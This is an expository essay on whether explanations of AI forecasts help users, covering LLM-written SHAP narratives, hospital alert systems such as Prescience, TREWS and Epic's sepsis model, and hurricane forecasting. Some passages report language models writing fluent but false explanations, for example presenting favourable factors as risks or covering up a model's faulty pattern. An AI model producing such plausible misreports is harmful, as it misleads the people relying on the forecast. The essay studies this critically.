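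The difference probably comes from the kind of decision. When people judge whether a review is positive, the AI's answer is the more likely one whether its confidence is 63% or 95%. At 63%, they should overrule it only if their own judgement is right more than 63% of the time, and few people know how often they are right. The road manager has a threshold set by costs, so a rise in the forecast probability from 10% to 40% changes the best action even if the manager knows nothing about weather. Decisions to evacuate a valley or put up flood barriers are more like salting a road than judging a review, so for these a calibrated probability is likely to help a lay user more than a reason would.

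A reason is most valuable when the user has information that the model lacks, such as that a river gauge is broken. The probability alone would not show that the forecast relied on the gauge. But the user can't correct the forecast by subtracting the river's share, because that share can include part of a joint effect with rain, as in the toy flood model. The user still needs a new forecast based on the correct reading.

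## Written explanations generated by language models

A score such as "lag_1: −11.8" means little to someone who hasn't studied attribution methods. Developers have therefore started using large language models to turn such scores into a few sentences of plain English. These sentences are easier to read than a chart, but most researchers have rated only how well they are written, not whether they help anyone judge a forecast.

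### From a forecast to a paragraph

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a typical pipeline to forecast a French household's electricity use one week ahead. The forecasting model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs are the electricity used in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. A version of SHAP for decision trees then divides the difference between each forecast and the average output, 177.4 kWh, among these nine inputs. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 receives the inputs, the forecast, the SHAP scores and the model's past accuracy, and writes at most six bullet points for a reader with no statistical training.

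In one case from November 2009, XGBoost forecast 175.4 kWh.

| Input | Value | SHAP score (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Week of the year | 46 | +24.0 |
| Use six weeks earlier | 162.3 kWh | −13.5 |
| Use one week earlier | 184.7 kWh | −11.8 |
| Other six inputs together | – | −0.7 |

GPT-4o copied the three main scores correctly. It then wrote that the season had raised the forecast "slightly", although the season had the largest score. It also attributed the downward push to "decreases in recent usage", which the scores don't establish. Usage in the previous week, 184.7 kWh, was lower than in the week before that but higher than the training average, and SHAP doesn't show which comparison affected the forecast.

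GPT-4o's explanation ended by advising the reader to trust the forecast to within about 25 kWh. The household used 208.2 kWh, nearly 33 more than forecast. The 25 kWh was the model's typical error over all 60 test weeks, so GPT-4o could have given the same margin for any of them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the forecast is off by more than 25 kWh in about one week in three.

Each step of the pipeline can lose or distort information. The SHAP scores add up to the difference between the forecast and a baseline, even when the forecast is wrong. The language model that turns them into prose may not mention the baseline or any joint effects of the inputs. It also drops most of the inputs to save space, replaces numbers with words like "slightly", and may add causes that the scores don't support.

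### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often language models misreport SHAP scores. Five language models wrote explanations for people whom a predictive model had marked for refusal of credit, promotion or law school admission, or for remedial classes. The researchers checked whether each explanation correctly described the three inputs with the largest scores as counting for or against the person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4% and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the explanation presented an input that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome.

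The texts for students show how this can happen. The study's rule assigned remedial classes to any student with at least a 10% predicted chance of failing. A student could reach that threshold even when all three of the largest scores pointed towards passing, as they did in a third of the cases. In these cases, two language models from Mistral presented favourable facts as risks, and wrote of past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class. The real reason for the assignment was the low threshold, which is part of the decision rule and not of the predictive model's calculation. A language model could make the same mistake when explaining a flood warning issued at a 15% probability to protect a care home.

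Such errors are especially harmful when the forecasting model has learned something strange. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested language models on deliberately altered SHAP tables. The language models appeared to correct entries that made little sense, such as past failures improving a student's prospects. If a flood model had wrongly learned that a high river lowers the risk of flooding, a language model trained on ordinary accounts of floods might hide the fault by writing that the high river raised the risk.

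*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check for this. A second language model extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the finished text, and any mismatches with the SHAP table go back to the first model for correction. The better language models already make few direction errors, so developers can probably fix this part of the pipeline. The check would still miss an unsupported "decrease", because the SHAP table has nothing to compare it with.

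An explanation can be rated highly without reporting how the model calculated its forecast. In *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models rated 660 explanations of electricity forecasts on a five-point scale. Texts based on SHAP averaged 4.28, compared with 4.24 for texts written without any attributions. Evidently, a language model can write a convincing account from the inputs and general knowledge about electricity use. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) rates explanations of stock-index and freight-price forecasts partly on persuasiveness. This is a questionable goal for an operator's display, because persuasion helps the operator only when the forecast is right.

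### Five tests of usefulness

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues tested whether generated texts helped readers with five tasks. They chose a pipeline whose texts had already earned high ratings, averaging 4.29 for GPT-4o and 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, and generated two texts for each of 60 test weeks. The readers were the same two models, both now old, rather than people. They were instructed to answer as someone with a limited background in statistics, and they made 2,730 judgments, rating their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

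The judges without a text still had the inputs and SHAP scores, so each comparison measures what the prose adds.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text | Correct if always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| The same, with a text for the right week or a different one | 45.0% | 47.9% (right), 45.8% (different) | 48.3% |
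| Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| Recognise a forecast made from abnormal inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | – |

The texts did not significantly improve the judges' performance on any task, but three of the tasks tested the texts poorly. To estimate an error, the judges chose among four ranges, and nearly half of the errors were between 5 and 15%. Always choosing that range would have scored higher than the judges did with or without a text. It may be impossible to predict from the data how wrong a forecast will be, in which case no explanation could have helped. The instructions also discouraged the judges from choosing a "safe" middle answer, which may have lowered their scores.

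Asking the judges to predict how the forecast would change was a fairer test. They did almost 5 points better with a written explanation, but that difference could easily be chance. Lukassen and colleagues found no benefit, but their experiments were too small to rule out a modest one.

The texts for a different week served as a placebo. Confidence averaged 3.81 without a text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. The researchers conclude that having a text raises confidence more or less regardless of its content. This is surprising because a text like the one from November 2009 quotes its forecast to two decimal places, so a judge could have seen that it belonged to another week. The effect was small, though, and differed between the judges. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the right text and 0.09 with the wrong one. GPT-4o's rose only with the wrong one, also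 by 0.09.

### False reassurance

The largest effect appeared when the researchers deliberately made the inputs abnormal. They replaced the previous seven weeks' electricity use with values that were far too low in cold months and far too high in warm ones. They then produced a new forecast, new SHAP scores and a new text, and asked the judges whether the forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they had no text, but only 15% when they had one.

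The texts could be faithful to the SHAP scores and still mislead, because they described how XGBoost had arrived at its forecast as if the inputs were sensible. Lukassen and colleagues had reason to hope that a language model would flag the absurd electricity use while writing about it, but it didn't.

Most of the evidence comes from one judge, DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 5% to under 1%, but it called almost every forecast reliable with or without a text.

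False alarms on normal weeks also fell, from 5 to 1.7%. The judges may therefore have become readier to call any forecast reliable, without becoming worse at telling normal inputs from abnormal ones. A standard measure of that ability is

$$d'=z(\text{detection rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. From the pooled rates, *d*′ is 1.12 without a text and 1.09 with one, so it hardly changes. An operator would still miss more bad forecasts, but a stronger prompt for caution might undo much of the harm.

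In this test, "reliable" meant only that the inputs were normal. The forecast was wrong by 15% or more in 19 of the 60 normal weeks, and a judge who called it reliable in those weeks still got credit.

### Do people react in the same way?

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested how well language models can stand in for people in studies of explanations. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, adapted versions of five experiments that had compared explanations with human participants, and measured whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.67 for the experiment on relying on AI advice, and GPT-4o scored 0.50. With three displays to rank, 0.50 means that two adjacent displays swapped places. Kenny and colleagues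 recommend such tests as a supplement to user studies, not a replacement. They compared rankings, not the sizes of effects, so the fall from 30 to 15% is not an estimate of what would happen with people.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people's decisions. Their 320 participants judged whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and across the explanation groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. GPT-4o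 made the predictions itself, so the experiment involved no separate forecasting model and no SHAP scores.

Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Martens and colleagues that compared written stories based on SHAP with the raw SHAP scores. They report that people who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the scores, but were no more or less likely to agree with the model.

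The most encouraging result with people comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used law school admission questions. People who read a language model's explanations were more accurate than those given any of the three other kinds of support. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, the highest rate among the four kinds of support. Readers can check these explanations on the spot, as with the maze paths, but they can't do that with a paragraph about SHAP scores.

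None of these researchers measured how often people followed wrong forecasts after reading SHAP-based texts about them. Nobody appears to have repeated the five tasks with current language models either. Newer models could be much better at recognising abnormal inputs, given how much GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 differed in this.

### The right weather in the right place

A language model can also describe a weather forecast directly from a map, without attribution scores. US National Weather Service forecasters write such descriptions, called Area Forecast Discussions, several times a day. *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) pairs 1,367,041 discussions from 117 locations with maps from a physical forecasting model. In its test, a language model receives a map with one forecast area marked and writes the discussion for that area.

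Common measures of text quality compare a generated text's wording with a human's, so they can miss a serious error about the weather. For Columbia, South Carolina, a language model described a trough of low pressure where the human forecaster had described a ridge of high pressure. The model's text scored almost the same on the common measures as a correct text for another city. It scored 0 on SPACE, a measure that Higgins and colleagues designed to check both the weather feature and its location.

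For pressure systems, the score is

$$\text{SPACE}=\left(1-\left|\frac{L_p}{L_p+H_p}-\frac{L_r}{L_r+H_r}\right|\right)\times\frac{L_p+H_p+L_r+H_r}{n}$$

*L* and *H* count the low- and high-pressure features that have a match in the other text. The subscript *p* stands for the generated text and *r* for the forecaster's, and *n* is the total number of features in both texts. Two features can match if they are of the same kind and their locations are related, as Colorado and the Rockies are. For example, if the forecaster mentions a ridge over Colorado and a trough over Texas, and the language model mentions a ridge over the Rockies and a trough over Maine, the ridges match but the troughs don't. The matched features are all highs in both texts, so the first factor is 1. Two of the four features have a match, so the second factor and the score are both 0.5.

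Higgins and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, all small open models released between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each model before and after *fine-tuning*, or further training, on the discussions. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, without fine-tuning, as their example of the state of the art in early 2026. The baseline, called *climatology*, was a real discussion picked at random from the same place and calendar month in the training years.

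| Source of the text | Score for single locations | Score for all locations together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (smaller), fine-tuned | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Climatology | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 without the map | 0.17 | 0.57 |

All four fine-tuned models beat climatology on pressure systems for single locations, which matters more to a local forecaster, but no model beat it across the whole country. An old discussion from the right month can mention many of the usual highs and lows, but it is less likely to fit one area on one day. Llama 3.2 scored 0.17 for single locations without seeing a map, so part of any score comes from plausible guesses.

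SPACE compares a text with the forecaster's discussion, not with the weather that followed. It covers one kind of feature at a time, so it did not penalize the Columbia text for an inch of snow that the model could not have seen on the map. In *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026), Higgins told UVA Research News that "it's not enough for the language to sound plausible".

### Describing the weather or explaining the model

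A forecast discussion can describe the predicted weather accurately without explaining why a model predicted it. Suppose an AI weather model forecasts heavy rain in Louisiana, and a language model writes, "Moist air from the Gulf will rise over a front and bring heavy rain." This sentence describes the weather and could accompany the same forecast from any model. "The rain forecast depends mainly on humidity over the Gulf" is a claim about one model's calculation. Both sentences sound like explanations of why rain is in the forecast.

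An explanation can describe the weather accurately without showing what the model relied on, which matters when new information arrives. If a weather balloon finds the Gulf air drier than in the analysis, an operator who read an explanation citing moist air may expect a new run to forecast less rain. But if the AI model relied mostly on the winds, the forecast would hardly change. The operator can check the description of the weather against maps and observations, while someone has to change the humidity and rerun the model to check what it relied on.

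The household texts can also mix facts about households (people heat their homes in November) with facts about XGBoost (the +24.0 for the week of the year). A display could put the two under separate headings, such as "Expected weather" and "What the model relied on", and leave the second blank unless someone has calculated it.

### A warning before the text

Lukassen and colleagues propose using a separate program to check for abnormal inputs by comparing each input with the range of values in the training data. The display would show any warning separately, before the written explanation, so that fluent prose would be less likely to obscure the problem.

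A simple range check would have caught every week the researchers altered. The code implies that recorded weekly use ran from about 64 to 273 kWh, and the researchers had set the latest week to about 51 or 328. The judges caught at most 30% of the altered weeks, though they had no list of normal ranges.

Real anomalies are harder to catch. A strict check produces false alarms. If each of nine inputs independently falls outside its normal range in 2% of ordinary weeks, about 17% of those weeks (1 − 0.98⁹) will trigger a warning. A global weather model has millions of inputs, so some would be out of range in every forecast, and a weather centre would have to check a few summary quantities instead. Checking inputs one at a time also misses odd combinations. For example, 250 kWh may be normal for a household in January but very strange in August.

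A forecast can be right even when its input is abnormal. The atmosphere before a record storm, when operators most need a forecast, may be unlike anything in the training data. A useful warning would identify the unusual input so that the operator can check the instrument or consult another model.

Lukassen and colleagues haven't tested their proposal. The apartment-price experiments support part of it, since people corrected the model more when a warning pointed out an unusual apartment. It is not known whether the warning works better before the text than after it. An experiment could settle this by showing people the same altered weeks in both orders, and could also include a display that withholds the text until the operator has dealt with the warning.

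## Hospital risk alerts: explanations in front of clinicians

An operating-theatre monitor shows a fall in the patient's blood oxygen only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system that forecasts such falls and shows the factors behind each forecast. The researchers also measured how well anaesthetists forecast with and without it, a comparison nobody made for the weather forecasters in Korea or the United States.

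### Five anaesthetists and an explained risk

Prescience makes two forecasts from hospital records. Before an operation, it estimates the risk that the patient's oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower at any point during surgery. During the operation, it estimates the risk of such a fall in the next five minutes. Lundberg and colleagues developed and tested it on 53,126 operations at two hospitals. It uses the same kind of boosted decision trees as the model that forecast the French household's electricity use.

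The display compares the patient's odds with normal odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The Shapley shares add up on a logarithmic scale, so on the scale of odds they multiply. In the example Lundberg and colleagues give, a normal pulse lowers the odds, while a low tidal volume (little air in each breath) and a high body mass index raise them:

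$$0.75\times1.4\times1.9\times1.2\approx2.4$$

The last factor, 1.2, covers everything else. An anaesthetist deciding whether to take a precaution would still need the probability itself. Odds 2.4 times as high as normal mean a risk of about 4.7% if the normal risk is 2%, and 37.5% if it is 20%.

Five practising anaesthetists reviewed recorded operations on a web page and made 198 forecasts before surgery and 523 during it. For about half of the cases they saw Prescience's risk and explanation, and for the rest they saw only the patient's record. Lundberg and colleagues scored them by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The AUC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient whose oxygen falls than to one whose oxygen doesn't.

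| Forecast | Anaesthetists alone | With risk and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The gains are large, but no group saw the risk without the explanation, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the explanation. The risk number alone might have produced all of it. The last column gives reason to suspect this, because the anaesthetists would have done better still by copying Prescience. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when the anaesthetists moved away from its forecast, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations evidently didn't show them when to overrule it.

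The test also differed from live surgery because the anaesthetists had no patient in front of them, and the researchers had set up the test so that oxygen fell in about half of the operations and a third of the five-minute windows. Lundberg and colleagues call for trials during live operations. Nine years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, find that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in the field but that the forecasting models remain largely unused at the bedside.

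A study needs one more condition to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the forecast. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a suitable design, in which clinicians choose a dose alone, then with the AI's dose, then with its explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the real explanations with shuffled ones, which served as a placebo much like the texts for the wrong week in the electricity study.

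One experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* made the same comparison with 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map added. Only the gain from the prediction was significant. Because the neurosurgeons saw the map last, some of the extra 0.8 points may have come from looking at the scan again.

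When a study reports that explanations improved results, it matters whether the advice people received was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in that experiment was correct, so following it more often was bound to help.

### A biased model whose fault was visible

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) deliberately included bad advice in their study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. The study concerned diagnosis rather than forecasting, as clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause of acute respiratory failure that patients already had.

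The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. According to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*, they diagnosed two cases unaided and then six with an AI model's ratings. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six cases and from a biased one in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The study randomly assigned 226 participants to also see a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, and 231 to see only the ratings.

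Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Healthcare Dive gives the changes from that level.

| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

With the accurate model, the heat map added another 1.5 points, a difference that could be chance in groups of this size. With the biased model, it recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, and that gain wasn't statistically significant.

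This result is discouraging because clinicians saw maps that revealed the model's fault and mostly failed to act on them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map in which the model has highlighted bone, whose density indicates a patient's age, instead of the lungs. This is the medical counterpart of the hail model's reliance on the time of day.

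One reason may be that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased. A heat map is also a poor way to show that a rating depends on the patient's age, since the clinician has to notice the highlighted bones and then work out why they matter. The researchers suggest that text might work better, although the texts in the electricity study gave false reassurance.

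The study is relevant to forecasting because operators must also decide how far to follow a model that shows its reasons. If anything, diagnosis should be easier, because the X-ray and blood results already contained evidence of the right answer, whereas a forecaster at noon can't measure tonight's river level. But forecasters see many outcomes, so they may learn to recognize a model's recurring errors in a way that three biased cases don't allow.

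Clinicians may also learn to judge explanations by how familiar they look. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP charts, and many said the charts agreed with their clinical experience. One clinician said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance," and another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Checking for familiar factors can catch a model that relies on bone density, but it gives false reassurance when a wrong forecast rests on sensible factors.

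### Sepsis alerts on the ward

Hospitals use forecasts to look for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and needs early treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 doctors and 7 nurses who used one such system, TREWS, at a 285-bed US hospital. TREWS had been running throughout the hospital for at least six months when the interviews took place.

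When TREWS raises an alert, its page lists the patient's measurements and puts a star beside the most important. To choose the stars, the developers replaced one value *x*ᵢ at a time with the population mean and ranked the measurements by how much the risk *f* changed:

$$I_i=\bigl|f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ set to its mean})\bigr|$$

The bars mean that only the size of the change counts, so the star doesn't show whether the value raised or lowered the risk. Replacing one value at a time can also miss redundant inputs, as in the hail example, so two abnormal results that point the same way may both go without a star.

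In practice the clinicians had little interest in the stars. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had. They did not expect understanding its logic in a particular case to change their decision. They had come to trust it by watching how it performed on different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how the developers had validated it. Norwegian weather forecasters described their trust in much the same way. But *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* lists opaque algorithms, false alarms and alert fatigue among the reasons some staff elsewhere gave for distrusting alerts.

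At the clinicians' request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble appeared, so that a doctor could check at the bedside. This delay shortens the warning time. Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered a judgement on 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they judged.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that confirming an alert within three hours was associated with an 18.7% relative reduction in deaths, or 3.3 percentage points, after adjustment for other differences. This is the best-known outcome figure, and it comes from the same five hospitals. However, nobody randomised how quickly staff responded. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a slow response may indicate an overwhelmed team, whose patients could do worse with or without an alert.

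A trial in Thailand did randomise the alert. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, against about 60% under standard care. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but neither result separates the effect of an alert from that of the reasons shown with it.

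The Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used in US hospitals, has a worse record. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined its scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They varied only the point at which they stopped counting its predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients flagged |
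|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs of treatment included antibiotics, fluids and certain tests, and in 85% of sepsis cases they came before the patient met the formal criteria. Before these signs appeared, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing, and a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other. The model has less data early in a stay, which may explain some of the decline. But the AUC was only 0.53 before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for microbes in the blood. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

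Doctors can easily ignore an alert that repeats what they already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as well as to the model.

### Factors that predict without causing

Suppose that doctors order a blood culture for 100 of 1,000 patients because they suspect an infection, and that 40 of the 100 develop sepsis. Of the other 900, 9 do. A model whose only input is whether a doctor ordered the test would give a risk of 40% with an order and 1% without. The average risk is 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%, so for a patient with an order, an attribution measured against that average assigns about 35 percentage points to "blood culture ordered", which accurately describes what the model computed.

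If the doctor cancels the test, the model's output falls from 40% to 1%, but the patient is just as ill. The real risk may rise, because the hospital will take longer to identify the infection. If doctors instead ordered the test for everyone, the model would predict a 40% risk for all 1,000 patients, and about 49 would still develop sepsis.

Statisticians distinguish the two situations by writing "do" when someone sets a factor instead of merely observing it. Assuming that the test itself neither causes nor prevents sepsis,

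$$P(\text{sepsis}\mid\text{ordered})-P(\text{sepsis}\mid\text{not ordered})=0.40-0.01=0.39$$

$$P(\text{sepsis}\mid do(\text{ordered}))-P(\text{sepsis}\mid do(\text{not ordered}))=0.049-0.049=0$$

SHAP describes the model, which has learned the first difference, but a doctor deciding what to change needs to know the second. The listed factor is still useful because it shows that the alert may only reflect a colleague's suspicion. Lundberg and colleagues hoped that anaesthetists would use explanations this way, to notice when a forecast was based on their own actions.

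The risk forecast by Prescience rose when the patient was breathing a low concentration of oxygen, as expected, but it also rose at high concentrations. Lundberg and colleagues think that differences between patients could explain the second rise. Presumably anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already in difficulty, in which case turning it down would be the wrong response. By contrast, a patient with low tidal volume is breathing too little and may well benefit from more ventilation. The display would show both high oxygen and low tidal volume simply as factors that raise the risk.

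About 20% of Prescience's forecast depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls, and Lundberg and colleagues infer that many of the falls in blood oxygen it predicts may be preventable. That claim is too strong, because being able to change a factor doesn't make it a cause. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may also mistake the factors in an explanation for causes.

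A low forecast can also mislead, because models learn from patients whom doctors treated. Suppose 20% of untreated patients and 2% of treated patients develop a complication, and doctors treated every patient in the training data. The model will forecast a 2% risk. If a doctor withholds treatment because the forecast is low, the patient's risk rises to 20%. Lundberg and colleagues therefore say that Prescience forecasts what happens under standard care, not if the anaesthetist does nothing.

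Weather forecasters mostly don't have this problem, since a warning doesn't change the storm. River forecasters may have it, as their model could learn that dam releases precede floods, partly because operators release water when they expect a flood.

### Validate the model or explain it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that today's explanations cannot guarantee that a decision about an individual patient is sound. Explanations may help describe how a model behaves in general, but in a single case the user often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible and relies on intuition instead. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers validated models rigorously, both on their own data and on data from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

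Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the objection applies mostly to images. A highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't show which feature of it influenced the model, but "glucose" or "body mass index" in a patient's record has a plain meaning, and a clinician can judge whether it should affect the prediction. They add that doctors already weigh conflicting tests and can treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence. They think users who misread explanations need training, and that misreading is no more a reason to abandon explanations than the misuse of p-values is a reason to abandon statistical tests.

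The reply is only partly convincing. The meaning of "blood culture ordered" is plain, but a doctor could still misunderstand its role in the forecast. Cinà and colleagues themselves acknowledge that explanations are not generally evidence of causal effects. Training seems worth trying, since so few of the clinicians in the X-ray study knew about biased models, but that study didn't test training.

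Their answer on validation is stronger. They see no need to choose between explaining a model and validating it, and suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. The Epic model shows how the two could work together. Validation against the criteria for sepsis had already shown that the model was weak, with an AUC of 0.62. The AUC fell to 0.47 for predictions made before any sign of treatment, which suggested that even this modest skill came largely from the doctors' own suspicions. A list showing that the model relied on doctors' orders might have prompted someone to check for this sooner.

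Validation doesn't guarantee that an individual decision is right either. It can show that 38% of alerts like this one turn out to be sepsis, which a doctor needs to know to weigh the risks of treating and of waiting. To find out whether a particular patient is among the 38%, the doctor has to examine the patient, as doctors using TREWS did.

### Rudin's case for models that need no explaining

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. A separate explanation can differ from the model it describes, and people don't need one if they can follow the model itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no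 interpretable model is similarly accurate.

Babic and colleagues also have a low opinion of post hoc explanations, which they say leave people with "ersatz understanding". But in the passage quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they describe the black box as typically the most accurate model, which is the usual objection to Rudin. If interpretable models miss more cases of sepsis, patients are harmed for the sake of transparency. Cinà and colleagues answer that simple models are not always less accurate. They cite one for predicting strokes that matched the best machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

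The accuracy lost by using a simpler model seems to depend on the task. Lundberg and colleagues compared Prescience's trees with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. The trees were clearly better for the five-minute forecasts, which had about 8 million training examples, but only slightly better for the forecasts before surgery, which had some 42,000. Under Rudin's rule, a hospital might keep the trees during the operation but would struggle to justify them beforehand. Even the linear model had thousands of candidate inputs, though, so it might be too complex for an anaesthetist to follow.

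The first apartment-price experiments showed that users can miss a model's mistakes even when its formula is readable. The Epic model is a form of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a risk. Such models are among the easier kinds to interpret, but Epic's is proprietary. If its inputs and weights had been public, a hospital's statisticians could have checked whether the inputs included doctors' orders before switching on the alerts, which is a more realistic safeguard than expecting a nurse to find the fault during a shift.

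## Hurricane Melissa: justifying a warning that rests on an unexplained model

On the afternoon of 23 October 2025, Melissa was a lopsided tropical storm south-east of Jamaica with winds of 40 knots (45 mph). The US National Hurricane Center forecast that it would become a Category 4 hurricane within three days. The center based this forecast partly on an AI model from Google DeepMind, which it had started using that season and whose calculation nobody could follow. Melissa became even stronger than forecast, but that alone doesn't show that the forecasters were right to rely on the model, because a badly supported forecast can also come true.

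### A week of forecasts

The National Hurricane Center publishes a discussion with each forecast, in which the forecaster on duty explains it. In the first, *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (21 October 2025), Cangialosi and Bucci forecast that strengthening would be "slow and steady, not rapid". The models disagreed about where the storm would go. The GFS, the main US global physical model, predicted a turn to the north-east, while others predicted that the storm would drift in the Caribbean. In *Discussion Number 2*, Cangialosi gave a physical reason for preferring the drift. The turn in the GFS forecast depended on Melissa becoming well organised, and Cangialosi expected *wind shear*, a change of wind with height that tilts a storm, to prevent that.

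By 23 October, forecasts of Melissa's strength had risen sharply. All 50 forecasts, or members, in the DeepMind model's ensemble now reached at least Category 3. In *Discussion Number 10*, Papin forecast a peak of 125 knots and noted that some regional physical models predicted an even stronger storm. Category 4 starts at 113 knots and Category 5 at 137.

| Forecast (US Eastern time) | Melissa's winds at the time | DeepMind ensemble | Official forecast peak |
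|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October, 11 am | 45 knots | Mentioned only for the track | 70 knots |
| 23 October, 5 pm | 40 knots | All members Category 3 or higher | 125 knots |
| 24 October, 11 am | 40 knots | All members Category 4 or higher | 130 knots |
| 24 October, 5 pm | 55 knots | Most members Category 5 | 135 knots |
| 25 October, 11 am | 60 knots | About 40 of 50 members Category 5 | 135 knots |
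| 26 October, 5 am | 120 knots | Not mentioned | 140 knots |
| 26 October, 5 pm | 125 knots | 48 of 50 members Category 5 | 140 knots |
| 27 October, 11 am | 145 knots | Mentioned only for the track | 145 knots |

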